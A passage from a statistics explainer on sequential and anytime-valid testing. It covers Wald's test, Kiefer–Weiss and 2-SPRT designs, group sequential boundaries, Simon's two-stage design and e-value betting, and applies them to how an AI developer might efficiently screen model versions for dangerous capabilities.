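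Lehmann then proves the converse, that for any boundaries with *B* < 1 < *A* and any starting probability, some choice of losses for errors and tasks gives Wald's test the lowest expected loss. Suppose another test had error rates no higher than those of Wald's test and a shorter average length at a 5% success rate. If the tester starts out almost certain that the rate is 5%, the tasks saved at that rate outweigh any extra tasks needed at 15%. The other test would then have a lower expected loss than Wald's, which contradicts Lehmann's result. The same argument works with the hypotheses reversed.

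### When the true rate is in between

A version's success rate will rarely be exactly 5% or 15%. At 9.2%, the log ratio does not tend to rise or fall, because the occasional large gains balance the frequent small losses. The test then flags the version about half the time, and it can take a long time to finish.

The average length here has to come from a related identity that uses squares, because Wald's identity would require dividing zero by zero. The average squared log ratio at the end equals the average number of tasks times the average squared change per task. Ignoring overshoot, the average length is therefore 2.94²/0.122, or about 71 tasks. Overshoot raises it to about 83 with Wald's boundaries.

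That is still fewer than 93, but the advantage disappears when the tester demands lower error rates. The average length at the in-between rate grows with the square of ln(1/*α*), while the length of a fixed-size test grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/*α*). Lehmann cites a test of 40% against 60% with both error rates at 0.5%. If the true rate is 50%, the sequential test averages 170 observations, while the fixed-size test uses 160.

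Anderson pointed out in *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that the test is longest when the tester may not care much which decision it reaches. Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Lorden (1980) thought that, in typical applications, the test's average length when the truth lies between the two hypotheses matters more than its length when one of them is true. Novikov and colleagues think the in-between case has limited practical importance, because the verdict there is little better than a coin flip, and they put more weight on performance when one of the hypotheses is true.

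Lorden's view seems more useful for a developer. If successive versions improve gradually, many will have success rates between 5% and 15%, and the developer has to pay to test those versions too.

Some runs are also much longer than the average, because Wald's test has no maximum length. With the adjusted boundaries and a true rate of 8.2%, Novikov and colleagues calculated an average of 72 tasks, but one test in a hundred needs 269 or more, which may be more than a developer has.

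### Limiting the length

The simplest remedy is truncation: the tester sets a maximum number of tasks and, if the test reaches it, decides by whether the log ratio is above or below zero. This raises the error rates. A truncated test can err only if Wald's test would have crossed the wrong boundary or if the log ratio at the cutoff is on the wrong side of zero. Its error rate is therefore at most the sum of the error rates of Wald's test and a fixed-size test of the maximum length.

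With a maximum of 93 tasks, this limits false alarms to 7.8% and misses to 9.7%. With a maximum of 182, the limits are 4.5% and 5.7%, so a generous maximum adds little error. Anderson combined truncation with boundaries that move closer together as the test goes on, and found that this considerably reduced the average test length when the true value lies between the two hypotheses.

In 1957, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest average length under the worst-case true rate. Statisticians have no general formula for solving the Kiefer–Weiss problem, but a computer can solve it numerically for yes-or-no results. It starts from a last possible task and works backward, deciding at each possible count whether another task is worth running. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) describes how the resulting boundaries start further apart than those of Wald's test and then narrow, so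 an early decision requires more evidence than a later one.

Novikov and colleagues computed the optimal tests of a 5% rate against a 15% rate. The averages and the percentile in this table are for true rates between 7.7% and 8.9%, where the Kiefer–Weiss test is longest.

| Each error rate | Fixed-size test | Wald's test, average | Wald's test, 99th percentile | Kiefer–Weiss test, average | Kiefer–Weiss test, maximum |
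|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 41 | 149 | 39 | 128 |
| 5% | 93 | 72 | 269 | 65 | 182 |
| 1% | 181 | 173 | 660 | 134 | 302 |
| 0.1% | 322 | 388 | 1,502 | 246 | 465 |

At error rates of 5%, the optimal test saves only seven tasks on average, and its main benefit is that it never needs more than 182 tasks. At error rates of 0.1%, the savings are much larger, and Wald's test averages more tasks than the fixed-size test.

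Such a test is easy to use once someone has computed the boundaries. Higgins (1969), in *Bernoulli Sampling Plans Which Approximately Minimize the Maximum Expected Sample Size*, printed 52 ready-made, near-optimal plans, including several for testing a rate of 5% against 15%.

*2-SPRT'S and The Modified Kiefer-Weiss Problem of Minimizing an Expected Sample Size* (Lorden, 1976) introduced the 2-SPRT, a simpler approximation that does not need this computation. It runs two one-sided tests at once. Each compares one of the two hypotheses with a success rate between them, which is 9.2% in the example. The developer flags the version when the data are 20 times as probable at 9.2% as at 5%, and clears it when they are 20 times as probable at 9.2% as at 15%.

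These thresholds guarantee error rates of at most 5%, by the same argument as for Wald's test. An early verdict takes more evidence than before. Five straight successes flag the version, and 46 straight failures clear it. But the test always ends within 200 tasks, because by then any mixture of successes and failures is at least 20 times less probable under at least one of the two hypotheses than under the rate in between.

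The thresholds are stricter than necessary. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, note that in symmetric problems the true error rates are at most half the stated ones, so a tester can lower the thresholds and stop sooner. For normally distributed data, Lorden calculated that the 2-SPRT is more than 99% efficient. For exponentially distributed data, Huffman (1983), in *An Efficient Approximate Solution to the Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, found that the 2-SPRT's worst-case average sample size was within 2% of the smallest possible.

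Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, measured what a tester gives up by using it. They simulated normally distributed data with a mean of 0 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other, and set the thresholds so that both tests had error rates just under 4%.

| | Wald's test | 2-SPRT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at either hypothesis | about 24 | about 27 |
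| Average length halfway between them | 42 | 37 |
| Longest of 60,000 simulated runs | 384 | 77 |

A test that never needs more than 79 observations in this case seems worth the extra three at the hypotheses. Testers may have overlooked the method partly for lack of software, since Stepanov and Novikov found no packaged version before writing their own.

### Hypotheses that cover a range of rates

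The developer wants to distinguish success rates of at most 5% from rates of at least 15%. Statisticians call these composite hypotheses because each covers many possible rates. Wald's test still keeps its error limits. Lehmann proves that, for data of this kind, the probability of a flag never falls as the success rate rises. Among acceptable rates, false alarms are therefore most common at 5%, and among concerning rates, misses are most common at 15%.

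The test is no longer optimal, however. By Wald's approximation, it needs about 8 tasks on average to flag a version with a 40% solve rate, while a test designed to distinguish 5% from 40% would need only about 5. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that no test has the shortest average length at every possible rate.

One remedy is to replace the fixed alternative with the success rate that best fits the data so far. This generalized likelihood ratio test adapts to very capable versions without requiring an advance estimate of their capability. But choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data inflates the ratio, so the simple proof of the error limits no longer applies and the boundaries need to be recalculated. The test is also only close to optimal, and the proofs of near-optimality hold for very small error rates.

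### Tasks that are not independent

The proof of the error limits adds up the probabilities of whole sequences, so the limits also hold for dependent results if the developer calculates those probabilities correctly. The optimality theorem, however, requires independence. For dependent data, Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite Tze Leung Lai's 1981 proof that Wald's test is still close to optimal under certain conditions when the error rates are very small.

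Treating dependent tasks as independent can greatly increase the test's error rates. Suppose the task set consists of groups of three near-identical tasks, and a version always solves either all three tasks in a group or none. If the developer runs each group in order and applies the usual rule, solving the first group is enough to flag the version. The false-alarm rate is then about 20% instead of 3.5%, and the miss rate is about 29% instead of 4.8%.

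The developer can fix this by counting each group as one result. The test then has its original error rates, but it needs as many groups as it previously needed tasks. For an acceptable version, that is about 55 groups, or 165 tasks if the developer runs all three in each group. The developer would do better to run only one task from each group.

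## Designs with a few planned looks at the data

Wald's test can stop after any result, which suits automated tasks that finish in minutes. Expert studies are slower. Novices take part in batches, biologists score each batch together, and the developer sees the totals only a few times before the study ends. A group sequential design sets in advance how many times the developer will analyze the data and what result would end the study at each analysis. An analysis done before all the planned data are in is called an interim look.

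Drug researchers rely heavily on these designs. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) describes them as the most widely used adaptive design in confirmatory trials, and reports that about 68% of published group sequential trials stopped early. (An adaptive design is one whose plan lets interim results change the course of the trial.)

### How repeated looks produce false alarms

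Suppose the developer compares novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. At each look, it calculates a z-score for the difference in their success rates. In a single analysis at the 5% level, it declares a difference if the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the model's help has no effect, the developer will still declare a difference 5% of the time.

Applying the same test at five equally spaced looks, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated such figures in 1969. They asked whether the problem becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests, and found that even a second look raises the rate to 8%.

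Each look is another opportunity for a striking difference to appear by chance, and the developer accepts the first one. The risk of a false positive grows more slowly than it would with separate studies, because each look includes all the earlier data. Five separate studies, each tested at the 5% level, would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time.

But the risk keeps rising as looks are added. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives 37% for 100 looks, 53% for 1,000 and 100% for an unlimited number. Each tenfold increase, from ten looks to 100 and from 100 to 1,000, adds 16 to 18 percentage points. Once the sample has grown tenfold, the early results make up only a tenth of it, so the z-score may have changed a lot. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies with 100 looks and got false positives in 37.6% of them.

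*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes researchers who add participants and test again, often in the mistaken belief that this is a legitimate way to increase power. Published guidance can also be wrong. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives a false-positive rate of about 19% for five interim analyses, but that is the rate for ten.

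### One early look

In 1989, Richard Simon published a two-stage design for early cancer trials, where researchers want to drop ineffective drugs quickly. The same design can screen AI models for a capability. Suppose a developer has a set of long tasks that are expensive to run because staff must supervise and grade each one by hand. Suppose also that a success rate of 10% is acceptable and 30% is concerning.

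The developer runs ten tasks and clears the version if at most one succeeds. Otherwise it goes on to 29 tasks and flags the version if at least six succeed. At a true rate of 10%, the probability of stopping early is

0.9^10 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.349 + 0.387 = 0.74.

The other 26% of versions need 19 more tasks, so the average is 10 + 0.26 × 19, or about 15 tasks.

Simon called this design optimal because it runs the fewest tasks on average when the true success rate is the lower of the two. The comparison is among two-stage designs that keep false positives at or below 5% and false negatives at or below 20%. His minimax design has the smallest maximum number of tasks under the same error limits. It runs 15 tasks, stops if at most one succeeds, and otherwise continues to a total of 25.

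| Design | Clear early if | Flag at the end if | False alarms at 10% | Misses at 30% | Average tasks at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | At most 1 of 10 | At least 6 of 29 | 4.7% | 19.5% | 15.0 |
| Minimax | At most 1 of 15 | At least 6 of 25 | 3.3% | 19.8% | 19.5 |
| No early look | – | At least 6 of 25 | 3.3% | 19.3% | 25 |
| Fewer misses | 0 of 12 | At least 5 of 29 | 15.2% | 4.6% | 24.2 |

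The minimax design never needs more tasks than the fixed-size test, and its early look raises the miss rate by only half a percentage point. The optimal design saves more tasks on average but sometimes needs four extra tasks.

A 20% miss rate may be tolerable when a laboratory has many other drugs to try, but it would be far too high for a serious hazard, since one concerning version in five would pass. About three-quarters of the optimal design's misses happen at the first look, because a version that solves 30% of tasks has a 15% chance of solving at most one of the first ten.

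The design in the last row of the table is better suited to screening for a hazard. It has the same maximum of 29 tasks, but it clears a version early only after 12 straight failures and flags at five successes instead of six. The miss rate falls below 5%, but the developer runs about nine more tasks on each acceptable version and sends 15% of acceptable versions on to a costlier test. If that test is accurate, most of these false alarms cause only extra work.

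### Boundaries for several looks

Simon's design can stop early only to clear a version. To stop early with a flag, the developer needs boundaries that keep the total false-alarm rate across all looks at 5%. Many sets of boundaries do this, and the two best-known come from Stuart Pocock (1977) and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979). *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* defines both.

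Pocock's test uses the same critical value at every look. For five looks it is 2.41, which corresponds to testing at the 1.6% level each time. The value rises slowly with the number of looks, from 2.18 for two to 2.56 for ten and 2.67 for twenty.

O'Brien and Fleming instead keep the boundary constant for the running total of the differences. Early on, the total includes few observations, so only an extreme difference can reach the boundary. As a z-score, the boundary at look *k* of five is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

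| Look | Pocock: z-score | Pocock: significance level | O'Brien–Fleming: z-score | O'Brien–Fleming: significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Suppose a fixed-size study needs 200 novices to have 90% power. To keep that power with five looks, Pocock's test needs a maximum of about 241 novices and O'Brien and Fleming's needs about 205. If the model helps novices by the amount the study was designed to detect, Pocock's test stops sooner, after about 135 novices on average, compared with about 150 for O'Brien and Fleming's. If the model makes no difference, both tests use more novices on average than the fixed-size study, about 235 for Pocock's and 204 for O'Brien and Fleming's.

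The O'Brien–Fleming approach therefore adds few patients to a trial that runs to its final analysis. A French trial of when to start dialysis-type treatment in intensive care used it with two interim looks, after 90 and 180 deaths, and a final analysis after 270. According to the trial's protocol, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the significance levels were 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%, and the planned number of patients rose only from 546 to 560.

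The better choice for a developer depends on what an early stop means. Pocock's boundary suits a test that stops early to raise an alarm, because the developer should detect a very capable version quickly and can check a false alarm. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary seems safer for a rule-out test, where an early stop clears the version, because it almost never allows clearance on the first few results.

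### Looks at times nobody planned

Both tests assume equally spaced looks, but studies rarely keep to schedule. Novices drop out, or a batch arrives late. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this by fixing how fast a study may use up its false-alarm allowance while leaving the dates of the looks open.

The simplest schedule spends the 5% in proportion to the data. If the developer plans for 200 novices and looks after 80, it has 40% of the data and may spend 2%, which gives a critical value of 2.33. If the look slips to 100 novices, it may spend 2.5% and the critical value falls to 2.24. At the next look, a computer finds the critical value that spends exactly the next share of the 5%, allowing for the overlap between the two sets of data. Other schedules spend almost nothing at first, which approximates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, or spend faster at first, which approximates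 Pocock's.

The developer no longer has to fix the number of looks, but the results so far must not influence when it looks. Suppose the z-score after 80 novices is 2.30, just short of the boundary, and the developer therefore adds another look five novices later. The calculation doesn't allow for looks chosen in this way, so the false-alarm rate can exceed 5%. The method also needs a planned total to calculate what share of the data has been collected.

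### Stopping because success looks unlikely

Drug researchers stop a trial for efficacy when the evidence that a treatment works is already convincing. They stop for futility, as Simon's early look allows, when continuing the trial is unlikely to show that the treatment works.

The consequences of stopping for efficacy or futility depend on the developer's null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the version is safe, stopping for efficacy flags it early and stopping for futility clears it early, so a futility rule adds misses (unsafe versions that are cleared). In a rule-out test, where the null hypothesis is that the version is unsafe, stopping for efficacy clears the version. Stopping for futility ends the attempt to clear it, which delays the developer but doesn't release an unsafe version.

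A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. With a binding rule, as in Simon's optimal design, the error calculation assumes that the tester always obeys it. If the developer sees one success in ten tasks and continues to 29 anyway, some acceptable versions will reach six successes and trigger false alarms. Always continuing raises the false-alarm rate from 4.7% to 6.4%, above the 5% limit. It also cuts misses from 19.5% to 9.3%, so a developer worried about a hazard might think the breach worthwhile. The minimax design stays within 5% whether or not the developer obeys the early stop.

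To make a futility rule non-binding, the tester calculates the efficacy boundary as if the rule did not exist. The tester can then follow or ignore the rule without exceeding the false-alarm limit. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, a draft guideline for drug regulators, generally recommends non-binding rules because the decision to give up often depends on information outside the main result, such as side effects.

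A non-binding futility rule protects only the type I error rate. When the null hypothesis is "safe", each futility stop still adds misses, and the developer has to limit those separately, for example with a second error-spending schedule.

### Estimates after an early stop

A study that stops because of its results tends to stop on a lucky or unlucky run, so its estimate is biased. With five looks and Pocock's boundary, a study with 90% power to detect the true effect has an expected z-score of about 1.6 at the first look, but it stops there only if the z-score reaches 2.41. About a fifth of such studies stop at the first look, and all of these overstate the effect by at least half.

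Stopping for futility biases estimates downward. In Simon's optimal design, the average estimate is 27.9% for a version with a true success rate of 30%, and 7.7% for one with a true rate of 10%. The error is much larger when a version with a 30% rate is cleared early. The developer then records its rate as 10% or zero, and anyone who later reads those records will badly underestimate it.

The developer can remove the overall bias by starting from the success rate on the first ten tasks, which every version attempts. That rate is unbiased but noisy. Averaging it over the possible splits of successes between the stages, as in the correction for a selected task set, makes it more precise. If a version solves 6 of 29 tasks, between two and six of those successes came in the first ten, and the weighted average is 2.6 out of ten, or 26%, compared with the simple estimate of 6/29, or 21%. The higher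 figure offsets the low estimates for versions that stopped early, so the corrected estimate is unbiased across all versions but not among the flagged ones alone.

Ordinary confidence intervals are also unreliable when the developer can stop early. If the model makes no difference and the developer stops at the first of five looks where the test statistic reaches 1.96, the final 95% interval excludes the true value of zero 14% of the time. Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull developed repeated confidence intervals, which replace 1.96 with the boundary's critical value. With Pocock's 2.41, each interval is 23% wider, and there is a 95% probability that all five contain the true value.

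### What drug regulators expect

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, endorsed E20, a draft guideline on adaptive trials, in June 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it for comment that September. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) says that the draft doesn't replace existing regional guidance in the meantime. In the United States, that guidance is the FDA's from 2019 (*ICH E20 "Adaptive Designs For Clinical Trials" and FDA Guidance*, 2025). Patra and Jha still treat E20 as a draft in their review, which runs to October 2026.

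Under the draft, sponsors should specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the stopping rules and the statistical methods before the trial begins. The main estimate of a treatment's effect should have little or no bias, and estimates and intervals should account for the interim looks. The draft also limits how early a trial may stop, because a treatment can be shown to be effective before enough patients have taken it for long enough to reveal its harms.

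That last requirement also applies to the expert study. Results from the first 40 novices might be enough to determine the average effect of the model's help, but show almost nothing about its effect on, for example, the few with some laboratory training. If those few are the main concern, the developer should set a minimum number of them to be tested before it can clear the version at any look.

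Staff who know the interim results may change how they recruit participants or measure outcomes, and no statistical adjustment can undo that. The FDA draft therefore recommends that an independent committee, not the sponsor, see the results. An AI developer faces the same risk, because staff who know that a version is close to the boundary could put more or less effort into drawing out its abilities.

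More data often arrive after the interim analysis that stops a trial and before its records are closed. Sponsors should report both the interim result and the result that includes the later data. A developer that runs tasks in parallel will also receive data after the analysis that stops testing, and it should not choose whichever of the two results it prefers.

### Planned looks in AI benchmarks

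The clearest application of these designs to AI models is *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM Research (July 2026). The team applied Pocock's boundaries to 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They replayed stored answers from a public leaderboard, covering six datasets and about 14,400 questions in all, as if the answers were arriving in batches. Each evaluation started with 600 questions and added 100 at a time.

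In their main result, stopping once a model's 95% interval had narrowed to ±2.5 percentage points saved 80% of the cost of the full benchmark. Reaching ±3 points took about 15% of the questions, and reaching ±1.5 took about half. The benchmark's score is a plain average of the six dataset scores, so the small, variable datasets contribute most of the uncertainty, and more questions from the large ones hardly reduce it. A rule that stopped when extra questions added little precision saved 44% of the cost and widened the interval by only 0.13 points.

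Most of the 80% saving comes from accepting an interval of ±2.5 points instead of the about ±1.35 points that the full benchmark gives. The width depends on the number of questions and the spread of the scores, and very little on how well the model does, so someone who wanted ±2.5 points could have picked a similar sample size beforehand. The sequential method helps when nobody knows the spread in advance.

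Comparisons between models benefit more, because a large gap can be detected quickly. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models and stopped each comparison when the difference became significant. This usually saved at least 60% of the questions for pairs more than 2 points apart. Pairs less than about 1.2 points apart typically used the whole benchmark without showing a significant difference. Many of these close comparisons ended sooner when the test could also stop on a finding that the two models were equivalent, meaning within 2 points of each other.

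Overall, the sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 200 questions from each dataset. But the fixed sample had only 1,200 questions in total, while the sequential test could use up to 14,400. The comparison shows the danger of picking a small sample by guesswork, but not that sequential testing gets more out of the same data. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed-size analysis has more power for a given number of questions.

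They also tried combinations of rules that a developer might use:

- Ranking five models drawn from the top 15 took 60% of the questions.
- Testing whether a new model was at least 2 points better than an old one took 63%.
- Estimating every model's score, while dropping those below 60 points, took 30%. Without the early dropping of 86 weak models, it took 50%.

These savings apply to answering and grading. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded the answers, and no stopping rule can correct its mistakes.

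### Can a tester stop for any reason?

Arviv and colleagues remark that a user can in principle "stop for any reason" without losing the statistical guarantees, which is true of some guarantees. Pocock's critical value limits the probability that the z-score crosses the boundary at any planned look. Stopping sooner only removes opportunities to cross it, so the false-alarm rate stays within 5% even if the tester stops because the money has run out. Repeated confidence intervals also keep their coverage, because they hold at all the planned looks together.

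Arviv and colleagues assume that the number of looks is fixed in advance. A developer that plans five looks but takes twenty uses a critical value of 2.41 when it needs 2.67. The developer also can't respond to a disappointing result at the last planned look by adding questions. Removing this restriction requires methods that don't need planned looks.

The 5% limit also applies to each comparison separately. Arviv and colleagues left out a correction for multiple comparisons to keep their study simple. Ranking five models involves ten pairs, and if all five were equally good, the chance of finding at least one false difference could be far above 5%.

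The guarantee on false alarms doesn't limit the probability of missing a real effect. In the study with five looks, Pocock's boundary and 90% power, the null hypothesis is that the model doesn't help novices. If the developer stops after the second look whenever the results haven't crossed the boundary, the probability of missing a real effect rises from 10% to 53%. The false-alarm rate is still below 5%, so the developer could truthfully report that the test kept its guarantee. In a rule-out test, the developer could also stop early, but a model version that hadn't yet crossed the boundary would not be cleared.

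## Tests that stay valid whenever you stop

Studies often depart from their plans because money runs out, a manager wants an early answer, or someone pays for more data after seeing a promising result. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Anytime-valid methods keep their error limits in all these cases, without a schedule for when to check the data. The theory behind these methods treats a test as a series of bets, an idea that the mathematician Jean Ville developed in 1939. The approach remained a small specialty until about 2017.

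### Betting against a hypothesis

Suppose the biologists admit one novice at a time, and the null hypothesis is that novices succeed 20% of the time with this version. A tester who doubts this starts with 1 unit of capital. Before each attempt, the tester bets all the money they have, which triples if the novice succeeds and halves if the novice fails. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payoff equals the stake, by the same calculation as for Turing's result. The bet is then fair and the tester cannot expect a profit, so a large profit is evidence against the null hypothesis.

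Here is how the capital changes over ten novices, six of whom succeed:

| Novice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds? | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Capital | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 45.6 |

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The payoff of a fair ticket and the capital after ten tickets are both e-values. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the tester stops, so the running capital is an e-process.

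The payoffs of 3 and 1/2 are the likelihood ratios for a success rate of 60% against one of 20%, so the capital is the same product that Wald's test uses. When the null hypothesis is a single success rate, every fair bet is a likelihood ratio for some alternative. Multiplying each payoff by its probability under the null hypothesis gives the alternative: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for a success and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for a failure. A reader can use this calculation to check whether a tester bet on a plausible danger.

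The same ticket works against the broader null hypothesis that the success rate is at most 20%, because it loses money on average at any lower rate. For more complicated null hypotheses, the tester can play a separate game against each possibility and report the smallest capital among them.

### Why large winnings are rare

By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. To see why, suppose the tester stops as soon as the capital reaches 20, or after some maximum number of novices. Every bet is fair, so the average capital at the end is 1. If the tester reaches 20 with probability *p*, those cases contribute at least 20*p* to the average. The other cases contribute at least zero, because the capital cannot be negative. So 20*p* is at most 1, and *p* is at most 5%. This limit doesn't depend on the maximum number of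 novices, so it holds however long the game lasts.

The ban on debt is essential because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be almost sure to come out ahead eventually.

In the example, a tester with a 5% limit can flag the version after the eighth novice, when the capital reaches 30.4. The flag remains valid even if the tester continues and the capital falls to 15.2, because the inequality covers every point in the test. But the e-value after nine novices is 15.2, not the earlier peak of 30.4, because nobody could have known at the time that the capital had peaked.

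This test resembles Wald's with the lower boundary removed, so it can flag a version but never clear one. To clear a version, the developer needs a second bet, against the hypothesis that the version is dangerous. If novices using a dangerous version succeed 60% of the time, a ticket that pays 2 for a failure and 1/3 for a success is fair, and five straight failures raise the capital from 1 to 32. The developer can run both bets on the same novices, with a separate error limit for each.

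### How much to bet

Any fair ticket against a 20% success rate multiplies the capital by 1 + *λ*(*x* − 0.2), where *x* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The tester chooses *λ*, the size of the bet. The ticket in the example has *λ* = 2.5. The largest possible bet on success, *λ* = 5, multiplies the capital by 5 after a success and loses all of it after a failure.

If the true rate is 60%, the largest bet triples the expected capital with each novice, while the smaller one only doubles it. But the first failure wipes out a tester who has bet everything, and there is only a 0.6% chance of ten novices without a failure. In 1956, John Kelly proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of the capital instead. Successive payoffs multiply, so their logarithms add, and over many bets the capital grows at a rate set by the average logarithm. Here that average is

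0.6 ln(1 + 0.8*λ*) + 0.4 ln(1 − 0.2*λ*),

which is largest at *λ* = 2.5. Kelly's criterion therefore leads back to the likelihood ratio. The average is then 0.38 per novice, and since ln 20 is 3.0, the tester needs about eight novices to reach 20.

A tester who bets on the wrong alternative still has the 5% limit on false alarms but may take much longer to detect a danger. If the true rate is 40%, a bet aimed at 60% needs about 127 novices to multiply the stake by 20, compared with 29 for a bet aimed at 40%. If the true rate is below about 39%, the bet aimed at 60% loses money in the long run, even when the null hypothesis is false.

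One remedy is to split the starting capital between several bets. With half on 60% and half on 40%, the tester's capital after ten novices is (45.6 + 20.3)/2 = 32.9. The total is always at least half of what the better bet alone would have produced, so splitting requires at most about two extra novices if the true rate is 60% and seven if it is 40%. Another remedy is to estimate the success rate from earlier novices and use that estimate for the next bet. The tester has to keep the estimate away from 0 and 100%, or a single unexpected result could reduce the capital to zero.

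### Intervals that hold at every moment

To estimate the success rate instead of testing one value, the developer can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true rate. To build one, the tester plays a separate game against each candidate rate and keeps the rates against which the capital has never reached 20. The true rate is dropped only if the capital reaches 20 in the game against it, which has a probability of at most 5%.

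The calculation is simple if the tester spreads the starting capital evenly over all alternatives from 0 to 100%. After *s* successes among *n* novices, the capital against a candidate rate *m* is

1 / ((*n* + 1) × the probability of exactly *s* successes when the rate is *m*).

With six successes in ten, the tester keeps every rate that gives this result a probability above 0.05/11, or 0.45%. At a rate of 20%, the probability is 0.55% and the capital is 16.5, so 20% stays in the interval. The capital is lower than the 45.6 that the bet aimed at 60% reached on the same data, because the tester did not name an alternative.

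| Successes | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence at that point | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 19–92% | 1.2 |
| 60 of 100 | 50–70% | 44–75% | 1.5 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57–63% | 54–65% | 1.8 |

Ramdas and colleagues report that confidence sequences tend to be 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary intervals. Width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so matching an ordinary interval's width takes about 2.3 to 4 times as much data.

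Many evaluations produce grades rather than successes and failures. Suppose the biologists grade each attempt from 0 to 1. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) tests each candidate average *m* with a bet that multiplies the capital by 1 + *λ*(*x* − *m*), where *x* is the grade. If the true average is *m*, this factor averages 1 whatever the distribution of grades. The tester can choose a new *λ* before each attempt, as long as no possible grade would make the capital negative.

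The method needs fewer attempts when grades vary little. Suppose the true average is 0.5 and the tester wants to rule out 0.4. If every attempt gets either 0 or 1, even the best bet needs about 147 attempts to reach 20. If every attempt gets either 0.3 or 0.7, a bet with *λ* = 2 needs about 24. The classic interval from Hoeffding's inequality is ±0.136 for 100 attempts in both cases, because it uses only the range of possible grades.

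Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also adapt the method to sampling without replacement from a fixed list, as an evaluator does when running part of a benchmark. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds confidence sequences for a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using older models' results to predict which questions the new model will get right. Poor predictions make the intervals shrink more slowly but don't invalidate them.

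### Adding evidence from a later study

E-values are especially useful in staged designs because they allow optional continuation, which means that a tester can multiply the e-value from one study by the e-value from a later one, even if the first result prompted the second study. Suppose a first group of novices gives an e-value of 6, which is promising but below 20. The developer pays for a second group, which gives an e-value of 5. The combined e-value is 30, so the developer can flag the version without exceeding the 5% limit.

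Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, explain this with a casino analogy. A gambler who reinvests the winnings from one fair game in another cannot expect a profit, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. Likewise, after seeing the first result, the developer can choose a different size, a different team and a different alternative to bet on for the second study. Nobody has to know what the developer would have done if the first result had been different.

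P-values don't combine this way. A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Two independent p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but a product of 0.04 or less occurs 17% of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

Several conditions apply:

- Both studies must test the same null hypothesis.
- The later bet must be fair given everything known from the earlier study, and the tester must fix it before seeing the new data.
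- Every study counts, including those with e-values below 1. A tester who leaves out the failures, or tries many bets and reports the best, loses the guarantee. Averaging several bets is allowed if the tester sets the weights beforehand.
- An e-value calculated for a batch of 20 novices is valid only once all 20 have finished. Stopping partway through requires an e-process.

The condition on the null hypothesis often fails when one stage is a screen and the next is an expert study. The screen might test whether a version solves at most 40% of the automated tasks, while the study might test whether novices succeed at most 20% of the time. A large product then shows only that at least one of these claims is false, so the version may be good at the tasks without helping novices.

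The developer can instead use the null hypothesis "this is a safe version" at both stages, with each test's known error rates. In the earlier example with 200 versions, a flag from the screen has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and a flag from the study has one of 45, for a product of 214. Multiplying them is valid only if the tests err independently. In the extreme case, the screen flags every version that the study would flag, and the study raises false alarms on 10% of the safe versions that reach it, instead of 2%. A ticket that pays 45 for those flags has an average payoff of 4.6, so it is far from fair. The correct payoff is the study's sensitivity among versions the screen flagged divided by its false-alarm rate among them, which is 0.947/0.10 = 9.5. The product is then 4.75 × 9.5 = 45, the same as the study's ratio alone, so the screen adds no evidence.

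Medical researchers can use optional continuation to combine trials. Ramdas and colleagues describe ALL-IN meta-analysis, a method that updates the combined evidence after every new observation from any trial. Researchers can use that evidence to decide whether to start, stop or expand a trial.

### What the freedom costs

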